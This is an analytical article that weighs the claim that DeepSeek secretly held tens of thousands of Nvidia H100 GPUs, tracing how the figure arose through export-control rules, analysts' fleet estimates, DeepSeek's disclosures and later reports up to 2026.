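# The claim that DeepSeek secretly held tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 GPUs

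## From High-Flyer's first chips to the Davos claim, 2021 to January 2025

On 23 January 2025, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the American company Scale AI, discussed the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with the television channel CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Days earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a language model that Wang rated roughly level with the best American ones. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, as quoted by McKenna (2025) in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. He added that the company could not talk about them "because it is against the export controls". The H100 is a processor for AI work made by the American company Nvidia, and the United States has barred its sale to China without a licence since 2022.

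Wang claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, that they were H100s, and that DeepSeek had got them unlawfully and was hiding them. Some of these claims could be true and others false. DeepSeek might have lawfully bought 50,000 Nvidia chips of other kinds, or it might have had a few thousand smuggled H100s and far fewer than 50,000 chips in total. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others, but much of the later argument mistakenly treated all three as a single fact.

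### The chips and the rules

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training a language model means repeatedly multiplying very large grids of numbers, a job far too big for one GPU, so engineers split it across hundreds or thousands. A chip's usefulness then depends on how fast it computes, how fast it exchanges results with neighbouring chips, and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast numbers move from memory to the arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is writing its answers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), explains that the chip then fetches a lot of stored data for each new piece of text and does little arithmetic on it.

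Four Nvidia chips matter here. The A100 dates from 2020. The other three belong to the following generation, called Hopper.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion operations a second) | Link to chips in the same server (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Lawful sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 1.6 to 2.0 | Until September 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.4 | Barred since September 2022 |
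| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.4 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Still lawful in January 2025 |

The computing speeds are rated peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format in AI training. Real workloads run well below them.

The US government stopped exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022 and issued general rules in October. The rules covered a chip only if it was fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the H100's computing speed, cut the speed of its links to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result to China as the H800. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen put Nvidia's sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 at more than $9 billion, though he had no separate figure for the H800. In October 2023 the US government tightened the thresholds and banned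 the H800 too. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory. By January 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the H20 was the only one of the three Hopper chips that Chinese AI companies could still buy.

A Chinese company could have owned tens of thousands of Hopper chips by the time Wang spoke without anyone having broken US law, if it had bought H800s in 2023 and H20s afterwards. A legal problem arises only if the chips were H100s, as Wang said, or H800s that arrived after October 2023.

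### What High-Flyer and DeepSeek had disclosed

DeepSeek's hardware goes back to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to pick investments. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023, financed it and shared its computers with it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, told Yu (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the hardware had grown gradually, from 100 graphics cards in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then to 10,000. He attributed the growth mostly to curiosity and said a purely quantitative fund would have needed only a few cards.

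According to High-Flyer's company history, its first large cluster, Fire-Flyer I, had 1,100 "accelerator cards" and cost about 200 million yuan. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters, who reviewed the fund's websites and posts, dates the cluster to 2020 and identifies the cards as A100s. That identification is doubtful, since Liang had his first thousand cards in 2019, before the A100 existed. The card type matters little, because High-Flyer retired the machine after 18 months.

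High-Flyer spent a billion yuan (about $138 million) on its second cluster, Fire-Flyer II, which Baptista dates to 2021. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a paper by DeepSeek engineers (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), describes the cluster as 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. It used a cheaper version of the chip that plugs into ordinary server slots, and the paper reports about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 server at 60% of the price. High-Flyer built the cluster before the export ban, so buying the chips broke no US rule. Yu cites a Chinese business magazine's count that no more than five companies in China, including High-Flyer, had over 10,000 GPUs.

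DeepSeek disclosed its Hopper chips in December 2024, when it wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained V3, the model that preceded R1, on 2,048 H800s. Baptista wrote that DeepSeek had also named the H20 as a training chip for V3 and its predecessor, but the V3 report mentions only H800s. DeepSeek's disclosures add up to about 12,000 chips, none of them H100s. Wang claimed four times as many, all of the most restricted type. That would have put DeepSeek level with Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 models on two clusters totaling 49,152 H100s, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025).

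In a July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek*, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He would have had a motive to say this whether he was hiding 50,000 H100s or could not get any, but the remark does show that the export controls were on his mind six months before Davos.

### What the V3 figures cover

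DeepSeek put the whole training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Nearly all of it, 2.664 million hours, went on the main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another 119,000 hours taught it to handle longer texts, and 5,000 went on final adjustments. The time and the cost follow directly:

- 2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days
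- 2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.58 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the sum covers only V3's official training, not earlier research or ablation experiments, in which engineers change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The sum also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. Much of the press still applied the figure to R1. McKenna, for example, reported that DeepSeek had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, but the calculation is for V3 and appeared a month before R1's release.

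Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management whom McKenna quotes, called the $6 million figure wildly misleading as a price for R1. He thought a run that cheap was possible if a laboratory had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters. This is a fair objection to the headline, but the GPU-hour figure could still be accurate.

A rough check supports the reported hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 running at its full rated 16-bit speed for all 2.664 million hours could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek therefore needed about 39% of that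 speed, which is ordinary for a large run, and it did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that Hopper chips process twice as fast. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but the number of tokens is known only from the company. Still, nothing in V3 requires a secret cluster to explain it. This contradicts Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, who told McKenna he doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s.

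V3's engineering also suggests that it was trained on H800s. Tensor parallelism, a standard way to divide a model among GPUs, splits each layer's calculation across several chips, which must then constantly exchange results. Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided it in training because the H800's slower links made it inefficient. A team training on H100s would have had less reason to avoid it. This evidence covers only the chips used to train V3, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had H100s elsewhere.

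The public argument most often went wrong by confusing the chips used in a training run with the company's whole fleet. A fleet is every chip a company owns or can use, and a training run uses part of it for a while. Other chips run experiments, train other models or answer users' questions. The run's 2.788 million GPU-hours would take 50,000 chips of equal speed about 56 hours if the work could be spread over them perfectly, so that total alone is consistent with a fleet of almost any size. The 2,048 chips used for the run set a minimum for the size of the fleet.

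High-Flyer's own records show that Fire-Flyer II ran 1.35 million tasks in a single year and used 56.74 million GPU-hours. That is about twenty times V3's total GPU-hours, or roughly six times the computation after adjusting for the slower A100. Months before V3, An and colleagues also argued that a cluster needs at least "tens of thousands of GPUs" to serve researchers who train several models at once. They were describing what such work requires, not how many GPUs they had, but it seems unlikely that the 2,048 chips used for the V3 run were all they had.

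One later disclosure suggests that DeepSeek did not have a large stock of spare chips. Zhao and colleagues report that the network they designed for V3's cluster could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they deployed just over two thousand. If so, export controls kept this cluster to about an eighth of its possible size. A company with tens of thousands of spare H800s would presumably have filled more of it. But the statement comes from DeepSeek, concerns one network, and appeared four months after Wang's accusation, when the company had reason to stress how few chips it had.

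### From "Hopper" to "H100"

The figure of 50,000 was in print about two months before Davos. In November 2024, ChinaTalk introduced its translation of the Liang interview with a short profile of DeepSeek. The profile cited the "best guess" of Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had upwards of "50k Hopper GPUs" through its access to High-Flyer's clusters, and contrasted this with the 10,000 A100s that the company admitted to. It did not explain how Patel reached the estimate, break it down by GPU type or suggest smuggling.

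Wang repeated Patel's figure of 50,000 but changed "Hopper" GPUs to H100s. "Hopper" covers the H100, the H800 and the H20. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. By that measure, 50,000 H800s equal 50,000 H100s, though with slower links, while 50,000 H20s equal about 7,500. Patel's guess could therefore describe anything from a modest fleet to a very large one, and the fleet could have been entirely lawful, but Wang's claim implied the largest possible fleet and an illegal one. SemiAnalysis objected at the end of January that 50,000 Hopper GPUs were "not the same as 50,000 H100", and published its own breakdown.

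Wang named no source for the number on air, and McKenna, Baptista and Zafar, in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, all reported the remark without tracing it. Patel's guess is the most likely origin, because the figures match and people easily say "H100" when they mean the whole Hopper family. This is still an inference, since Wang dealt with most of the large American laboratories and could have heard the number from one of them, or he and Patel could have had a source in common.

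### Wang's evidence and the reaction

Wang offered no documents, shipping records or witnesses, and Baptista reported that he spoke "without evidence". Many later retellings dropped his hedge, "my understanding". The longer passage that Zafar quotes begins with Wang saying that Chinese laboratories in general "have more H100s than, than people think". His explanation for DeepSeek's silence also makes the claim hard to test, because a company would not mention H100s whether it held them illegally or had none.

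Wang had a commercial stake in the AI race. Scale sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, all competitors of DeepSeek, as CNBC's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025) noted in its report of the interview. The company was worth more than $13 billion by May 2024, according to IT Brew (2024). In the same interview, Wang called the contest with China an "AI war" and said the United States would need huge computing capacity. The claim about hidden H100s fitted that outlook. If DeepSeek had caught up by breaking the rules on chips, then chips still decided the race and his customers were right to keep buying them. DeepSeek's rise may also have threatened Scale's own business, a possibility raised in the title of The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?*.

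None of this shows that he was wrong. He was well placed to hear industry talk, and he put the model on a par with the best American systems. In the clip that CNBC later replayed, transcribed by GoTranscript, he also predicted that the controls would limit DeepSeek "on a go-forward basis". People who quoted him as proof that the controls had failed tended to omit this prediction.

CNBC's written story that day reported Wang's belief that China had more H100s than people supposed, but left out the figure of 50,000. His remark might have drawn little notice if the market had not fallen the following Monday, 27 January, as investors took in what DeepSeek said it had done with a few thousand weakened chips. Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% and the Nasdaq index 3.1%, according to The Express Tribune, and Fortune (2025) put the loss in Nvidia's market value at $600 billion. American companies' plans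 to buy hundreds of thousands of better chips looked extravagant if a frontier model needed only 2,048 H800s, but sound if DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s.

CNBC replayed Wang's clip that day and asked its guests whether the fall was a buying opportunity. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, thought it was one of the best in a decade, and listed whether DeepSeek had H100s among the details that still needed checking. The case for holding Nvidia shares did not depend on whether DeepSeek had them. Fortune reported a simpler argument then common in Silicon Valley, that cheap AI would not reduce demand for the chips needed to run it at scale.

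On the same Monday, Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of Wang's remark. His reply publicized the claim, but he gave no evidence either. Musk owned xAI, which competed with DeepSeek and boasted of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so he too had an interest in chips being decisive. Two days later, Sherwood News noted reports that H100s were reaching China through middlemen on the black market. Such smuggling made Wang's accusation possible, but the article cited no evidence that DeepSeek had bought any of those chips.

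Nvidia, by contrast, described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the export controls, in a statement covered by Saleem in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. The statement carries some weight because Nvidia knows who its direct customers are. But Nvidia knows much less about where chips go after a reseller has them, and it had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect from stricter rules. The statement also addressed DeepSeek's work rather than every chip the company held. DeepSeek could have trained V3 entirely on lawful H800s while running H100s elsewhere.

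Within days, the claim was being repeated with varying degrees of certainty. Mediaite's *‘It Is Mind-Blowing’ And Left Me ‘Scared’* quoted Andrew Ross Sorkin, who had conducted the interview, recalling on 27 January that Wang had suggested it was "possible" that DeepSeek used some of Nvidia's best chips, "perhaps". The Express Tribune wrote that Wang had "confirmed" the use of banned H100s. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* went furthest, attributing the information to DeepSeek's chief executive rather than to Wang. DeepSeek did not respond to Baptista's request for comment.

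## Analysts' estimates of DeepSeek's fleet, early 2025

On 31 January 2025, eight days after Wang's interview, Dylan Patel and three colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a breakdown of the total Patel had guessed in November. They still believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, but thought only about 10,000 were H100s, a fifth of what Wang had claimed. They thought about 10,000 more were H800s and that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" H20s.

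The free part of the report gives no number for the H20s, but subtraction leaves 30,000. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same figure in its summary of the estimate. It also lists the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought earlier, which brings the total to 60,000 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them at more than one site, and used them for trading, research, and training and running models.

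This total reaches 50,000 only if it includes H20s that SemiAnalysis itself described as on order. If none had arrived by the end of January, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Hopper chips. Supply was no obstacle, since SemiAnalysis thought Nvidia had made over a million H20s in the previous nine months. But writers soon stopped distinguishing between chips DeepSeek had ordered and chips it owned. CSIS counted the 30,000 H20s as part of DeepSeek's existing infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* described "additional purchases" of H20s and a fleet that the company "has".

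A remark Patel made soon afterwards suggests that many of the H20s had not yet arrived. In early February he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that DeepSeek had stopped accepting new users because it didn't have enough GPUs to serve its model. H20s are best suited to serving users. Demand was extraordinary that week, so even 30,000 working H20s might not have met it, but the shortage is easier to explain if many of them hadn't arrived.

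### Counting the fleet in H100s

The estimate falls short of Wang's claim when converted into H100-equivalents. An H800 counts as one H100. Apart from the H800's slower links, The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* notes only one difference, a cap on 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that AI training hardly uses. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, 2025) puts the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's, so 30,000 H20s count as about 4,500 H100s.

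By memory bandwidth, the better measure for running a finished model, each H20 is worth about 1.18 H100s.

| Chip | Estimated number | H100-equivalents by computing speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 35,300 |
| All Hopper chips | 50,000 | 24,500 | 55,300 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 4,700 |

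The 50,000 Hopper chips were worth about 24,500 H100s by computing speed, or half of what Wang claimed, and slightly more than 50,000 by memory bandwidth. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a policy paper arguing for a ban on the H20, gives a similar result to the bandwidth comparison. It rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model), so 30,000 H20s would do the inference work of 36,000 H100s.

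Which total is more useful depends on the purpose. Computing speed is the better guide to a training run like V3's, but it is less reliable for a reasoning model such as R1. Training such a model includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Heim and Sihao Huang pointed out in a guest article for ChinaTalk that this process depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so H20s would have been more useful for R1 than the figure of 4,500 suggests.

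The first total also depends heavily on the H100s, the most disputed chips, which make up a fifth of the estimated Hopper fleet but about 41% of its computing speed. Without them, the fleet's computing speed falls to the equivalent of 14,500 H100s, and without the H20s as well, to 10,000.

### What the estimate rested on

SemiAnalysis introduced its chip counts with "we believe". The free text includes no invoices, shipping records or photographs of data centres, and it refers readers to the firm's paid Accelerator Model for more detail. CSIS attributes the estimate to anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely and may well have had good sources, but nobody outside the firm could check them. Patel said on the podcast that no exact public count of DeepSeek's GPUs existed.

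Patel and his colleagues also gave indirect reasons to expect a large fleet. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 GPUs in 2021, had been "fantastically profitable" in Patel's words, and had moved steadily further into AI, so it would be odd if it had bought only 2,048 more. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's job advertisements promised recruits unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs. This is the closest the company has come to an admission, but recruiters have reason to exaggerate, and the total could include the old A100s.

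Patel also compared DeepSeek with Meta, which had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s after disclosing purchases of more than 400,000 GPUs. Meta's run used about 4% of its chips, and DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs were likewise about 4% of the estimated 50,000. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meta uses most of its GPUs to choose posts and videos for its enormous number of users, as Patel acknowledged, and DeepSeek had few users before January 2025.

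Experiments don't account for the estimate of 50,000 GPUs either. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and the podcast's other guest, said that experiments for a notable new model usually take two to four times as much computing as its final run. For V3, that would mean 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours on top of the 2.8 million reported. The same 2,048 H800s could have done both the experiments and the final run in 170 to 284 days, so Lambert's rule implies a fleet of a few thousand chips. The rest of the estimate has to come from other models, the hedge fund's trading, or the sources that SemiAnalysis didn't name.

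DeepSeek's paper on R1 did not disclose how much computing the model had taken. SemiAnalysis also treated this omission as evidence, inferring that the number would have shown "that they have more GPUs than their narrative suggests". That is possible, but American laboratories routinely leave out the same information, and a company may keep its methods or costs private even if it has no hidden chips.

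### The cost figures and Luk's objections

SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek's spending on GPUs exceeded $500 million. Patel had given the Financial Times the same minimum a few days earlier, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*. SemiAnalysis put the cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion, and of operating them at another $944 million. CSIS gives the server cost more exactly as $1.63 billion, or about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips.

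The server figure was originally $1.3 billion. That number still appears in an extract on the website OODA Loop and in Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek*, which compared it with the $6 million for V3 as though the two measured the same thing. The commentator Glenn Luk found that the cost table's totals left out a column and added up averages, which cannot give a meaningful sum.

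The later change fits Luk's complaint about the missing column. It raised the server cost by about $330 million, or $33,000 a chip if the column covered 10,000 chips. Patel told the podcast that a GPU server cost $240,000 to $250,000 in the United States, or about $31,000 a chip at eight chips a server, so the omitted column was probably the H100s or the H800s. SemiAnalysis must have made the correction, since the new number is in its report, but it neither marks the change nor answers Luk in the free text. The mistake was in the addition and doesn't affect the estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had, though it suggests that SemiAnalysis published in a hurry.

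Luk's second objection, that High-Flyer could not have paid for such a fleet, matters more. High-Flyer's largest disclosed hardware purchase, the billion yuan for Fire-Flyer II, is about a twelfth of $1.63 billion. Patel would presumably point to the fund's profits, but he put no number on them, and Liang's remark that money had never been the problem gives no details of the fund's finances. The objection is much weaker if the H20s were still on order and largely unpaid for. At $31,000 a chip, servers for 20,000 H100s and H800s would have cost about $620 million. That is still more than four times the price of Fire-Flyer II, but a very successful hedge fund might have been able to pay it.

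Luk also suggested that DeepSeek may have rented some of its chips. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed in its own V3 calculation, renting 10,000 H100s for a full year would cost about $175 million, with no upfront purchase. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek had unlimited access to Chinese and foreign cloud providers, which rent out computing. SemiAnalysis thought that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, but its phrase "has access to" would also cover rented chips, and the free text does not distinguish these from chips that DeepSeek owned.

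### Heim and other outside assessments

At the end of January, Heim and Huang published an article with a third version of the claim, writing that DeepSeek "reportedly maintains a 50,000 H800 cluster". Patel had said Hopper GPUs and Wang had said H100s. A fleet of 50,000 H800s would have been lawful if it arrived before the October 2023 ban, and it would have had twice the computing speed of the mixture that SemiAnalysis described. The word "reportedly" shows that Heim and Huang were repeating a figure, and Heim doesn't seem to have made his own count. His RAND commentary with Lin, published five days after the SemiAnalysis breakdown, mentioned only the 10,000 A100s and the H800s that DeepSeek said it had used for V3.

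Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, repeated the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips in an essay that January, excerpted by AI for Less Suffering, but warned that "we can't be certain it is true". He put the chips' cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. Like Heim and Huang, he was relaying a report. Many respected people had repeated the number by the middle of February, but every version that can be traced came from SemiAnalysis.

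NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a brief from the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips unsubstantiated and the number of H800s unknown. Its doubts carry some weight because it also criticized the opposite view, calling press claims that DeepSeek had worked with limited or inferior hardware "overblown".

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that DeepSeek's design choices for the model "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He argued that with H100s the company would probably have used a larger cluster and spent less effort working around slow links. CSIS accepted this for V3 but not for the rest of the fleet. Timing also weakens the argument as evidence against the estimated 10,000 H100s. Patel dated the purchase of the V3 cluster to late 2023, and industry sources told CSIS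 that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. DeepSeek could therefore have designed its software around the H800 and acquired H100s afterwards.

### Which of the chips were lawful

If the SemiAnalysis breakdown is right, about five-sixths of the 60,000 chips (the A100s, H800s and H20s) were types that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China when it sold them. The H800s are slightly less certain because Patel's "late 2023" could mean before or after the October ban, and a delivery in November or December would have needed a licence.

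IFP raised a separate problem about how buyers use the chips. A US rule forbids the export of many chips to China, even types that need no licence, if the exporter knows or has reason to believe that they will go into a "supercomputer", defined by its total computing power. IFP calculated that a Chinese company could put no more than about 2,700 H20s in one data centre without crossing the limit, and judged that DeepSeek's V3 cluster had probably crossed it. At that limit, DeepSeek would have needed at least twelve sites for 30,000 H20s. IFP later added a note that the US government had told Nvidia its H20 exports violated this rule. So even the lawful types could have involved a breach, but it would depend on what the seller knew and would be quite different from the breach Wang alleged.

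Only the H100s match his accusation. CSIS notes that even Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries couldn't lawfully buy them. But Heim and Huang wrote that export controls did not cover cloud access, and Patel described renting H100s abroad as completely legal until new rules in January 2025. Those rules still allowed Chinese customers to rent clusters of fewer than 2,000 GPUs. If DeepSeek's "access" to 10,000 H100s meant renting them in, say, Malaysia during 2024, it broke no export rule.

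Patel did not think that was the explanation. He told the podcast that DeepSeek had some H100s "which were smuggled in", without saying how he knew or how many. He estimated that middlemen had diverted 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs to China in the previous year. Ten thousand H100s would be 3% to 5% of that total and, at the $300,000 he quoted for a server in China, would have cost about $375 million. The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in 2024, and CSIS reports that each network showed evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. A buyer could therefore have found 10,000 H100s on the black market, but neither Patel nor CSIS identified a shipment to DeepSeek.

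## Evidence that appeared later, February 2025 to November 2026

A month after SemiAnalysis published its breakdown, DeepSeek released a count of the chips it was using to answer its users. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the figures, which cover the 24 hours to midday on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. V3 and R1 together occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server held eight H800s, for a total of 2,224 chips at the peak and about 1,814 on average.

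The peak of 2,224 chips is a minimum for the fleet, since other chips could have been doing other work. But Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* includes a copy of the overview, which says that DeepSeek ran the service "across all nodes" by day and returned some of them to research and training at night. Taken literally, "all nodes" means that the whole pool was 2,224 chips, barely more than the 2,048 that trained V3. A company with 10,000 H800s would have had little reason to take chips away from its researchers every morning. The phrase may cover only one site, though, and SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had several.

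DeepSeek also wrote that it served both models entirely on H800s. The 30,000 H20s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would have suited this work best, so most of them had probably not arrived four weeks after that estimate. The overview is much weaker evidence about H100s, because a company hiding H100s would have left them out of a public post.

### Accusations and disclosures, April to September 2025

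On 16 April 2025 a US House committee published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In a later letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) summed up its finding on hardware by saying that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". This wording gives Wang's claim little support, because it would fit a company that used only H800s, all bought lawfully before that chip was restricted in October 2023.

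In June, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s procured after the export controls began, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The officials named the same chip as Wang, and they may have had intelligence unavailable to outside analysts. But "large volumes" could mean 2,000 chips or 20,000. The timing adds almost no information, because the United States barred the H100 in 2022, before Chinese companies could have bought many. "Access", the word SemiAnalysis had also used, could include chips that DeepSeek rented abroad, which was lawful in 2024.

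Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. In January, Nvidia had said only that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules. The new denial was more specific, but it still could not cover chips resold by middlemen.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying V3 model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News adds that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s, or 40,960 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek had assumed for V3, that would cost about $82,000. The full $294,000 would buy 147,000 GPU-hours at the same price, so it must cover other stages of the work as well. Even 147,000 GPU-hours is only about 5% of V3's training time, and V3's 2,048 chips could have done it in three days.

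SemiAnalysis had treated DeepSeek's silence about how much computing R1 used as a sign that the figure would reveal a larger GPU fleet. The published figure did not reveal one, which removes one reason to suspect a large fleet but does not rule it out.

The paper also mentioned A100s, which DeepSeek had used to prepare experiments with a smaller model. CTV News called this the first time the company had acknowledged owning any, although DeepSeek engineers had described a cluster of 10,000 in 2024. A stock of A100s bought before the ban has no bearing on the suspicions about H100s, though The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentioned the two together. The same article reported that Nvidia had confirmed delivering the H800s before the restrictions took effect. If the 512 chips came from the V3 cluster, as seems likely, Nvidia's confirmation mostly removes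 the doubt that Patel's "late 2023" had left about when DeepSeek received that cluster.

### Nvidia's records and the first Blackwell reports

According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its next model with thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips that smugglers had dismantled overseas and brought into China. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, to which the H100 belongs, and Nvidia may not export Blackwell chips to China without a US licence. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched".

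In a letter to the Secretary of Commerce on 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, described internal Nvidia records showing that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He quoted an internal report that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", and argued that Nvidia's help had let DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance from "deprecated" chips.

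The words quoted from Nvidia's files appear verbatim in the technical report that DeepSeek published in December 2024. So does the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which Moolenaar also took from the files. Nvidia's staff were probably copying from DeepSeek's report, so the files are poor independent confirmation of DeepSeek's account of the GPU-hours.

Moolenaar mentioned only H800s, and his omission of H100s is more informative. He was attacking both companies and had obtained documents from Nvidia, so he had a strong reason to mention H100s if the documents showed DeepSeek using them. He also conceded that DeepSeek had been on no American blacklist when Nvidia worked with it and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner. This is modest evidence against Wang on the type of chip and on illegality, since engineers who help a customer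 tune its software usually learn what hardware it runs on. DeepSeek could still have kept H100s at another site and never discussed them with Nvidia.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips despite the US restrictions. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) points out that the official did not say how the government knew. Over the next nine months, nobody published technical evidence for or against either Blackwell report.

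### Liang's figure for investors

DeepSeek completed its first outside fundraising in May 2026. It raised 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang, according to The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works. A document that claimed to be a transcript of Liang's four-hour online meeting with investors then spread on the Chinese internet. According to the document, Liang said DeepSeek had a capacity of about 20,000 H-equivalents, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

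If "most" means more than half, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents before the spring of 2026. The SemiAnalysis breakdown implies about 24,500 H100-equivalents a year earlier, and Wang's claim implies 50,000. DeepSeek's disclosures fit the transcript much better than they fit either of those figures. The 2,224 H800s in the inference overview and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s are together about as fast as 5,400 H100s.

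This text would be the best evidence yet on the number of chips if it could be trusted, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The Low Down called parts of it sensitive and published only a selection, without the chip figures.

Speech recognition may also have garbled the text. In one exchange about how good DeepSeek's coding agent should become, the target appears as "MILES", "office" and "MIS". The Low Down explains the odd word as the name of an internal training framework. Yet Liang seems to be comparing levels of ability, so "Opus" and "Mythos", two Anthropic models, would make more sense. Speech recognition can also get numbers wrong, and those errors are harder to spot.

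The unit is also unclear. "H-equivalent" presumably means H100-equivalent, but Liang could have meant the H800, which computes as fast as the H100, or the H20, which is much slower. Twenty thousand H20s compute about as fast as 3,000 H100s. Liang's figure might also leave out chips that High-Flyer owns or that DeepSeek rents, whereas SemiAnalysis counted everything the two companies could use. If DeepSeek had rented 10,000 H100s in 2024 and let the contracts lapse, both the SemiAnalysis estimate and Liang's figure could be roughly right.

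Liang had a motive to stress scarcity, since a chip shortage would help justify asking investors for money and excuse trailing American rivals. He told investors that those rivals had started earlier, "with more capital and more cards". But he attributed much of the gap to a shortage of high-quality training data, and said that neither money nor cards limited how fast DeepSeek could catch up there. Misleading investors about his main asset would also have been risky.

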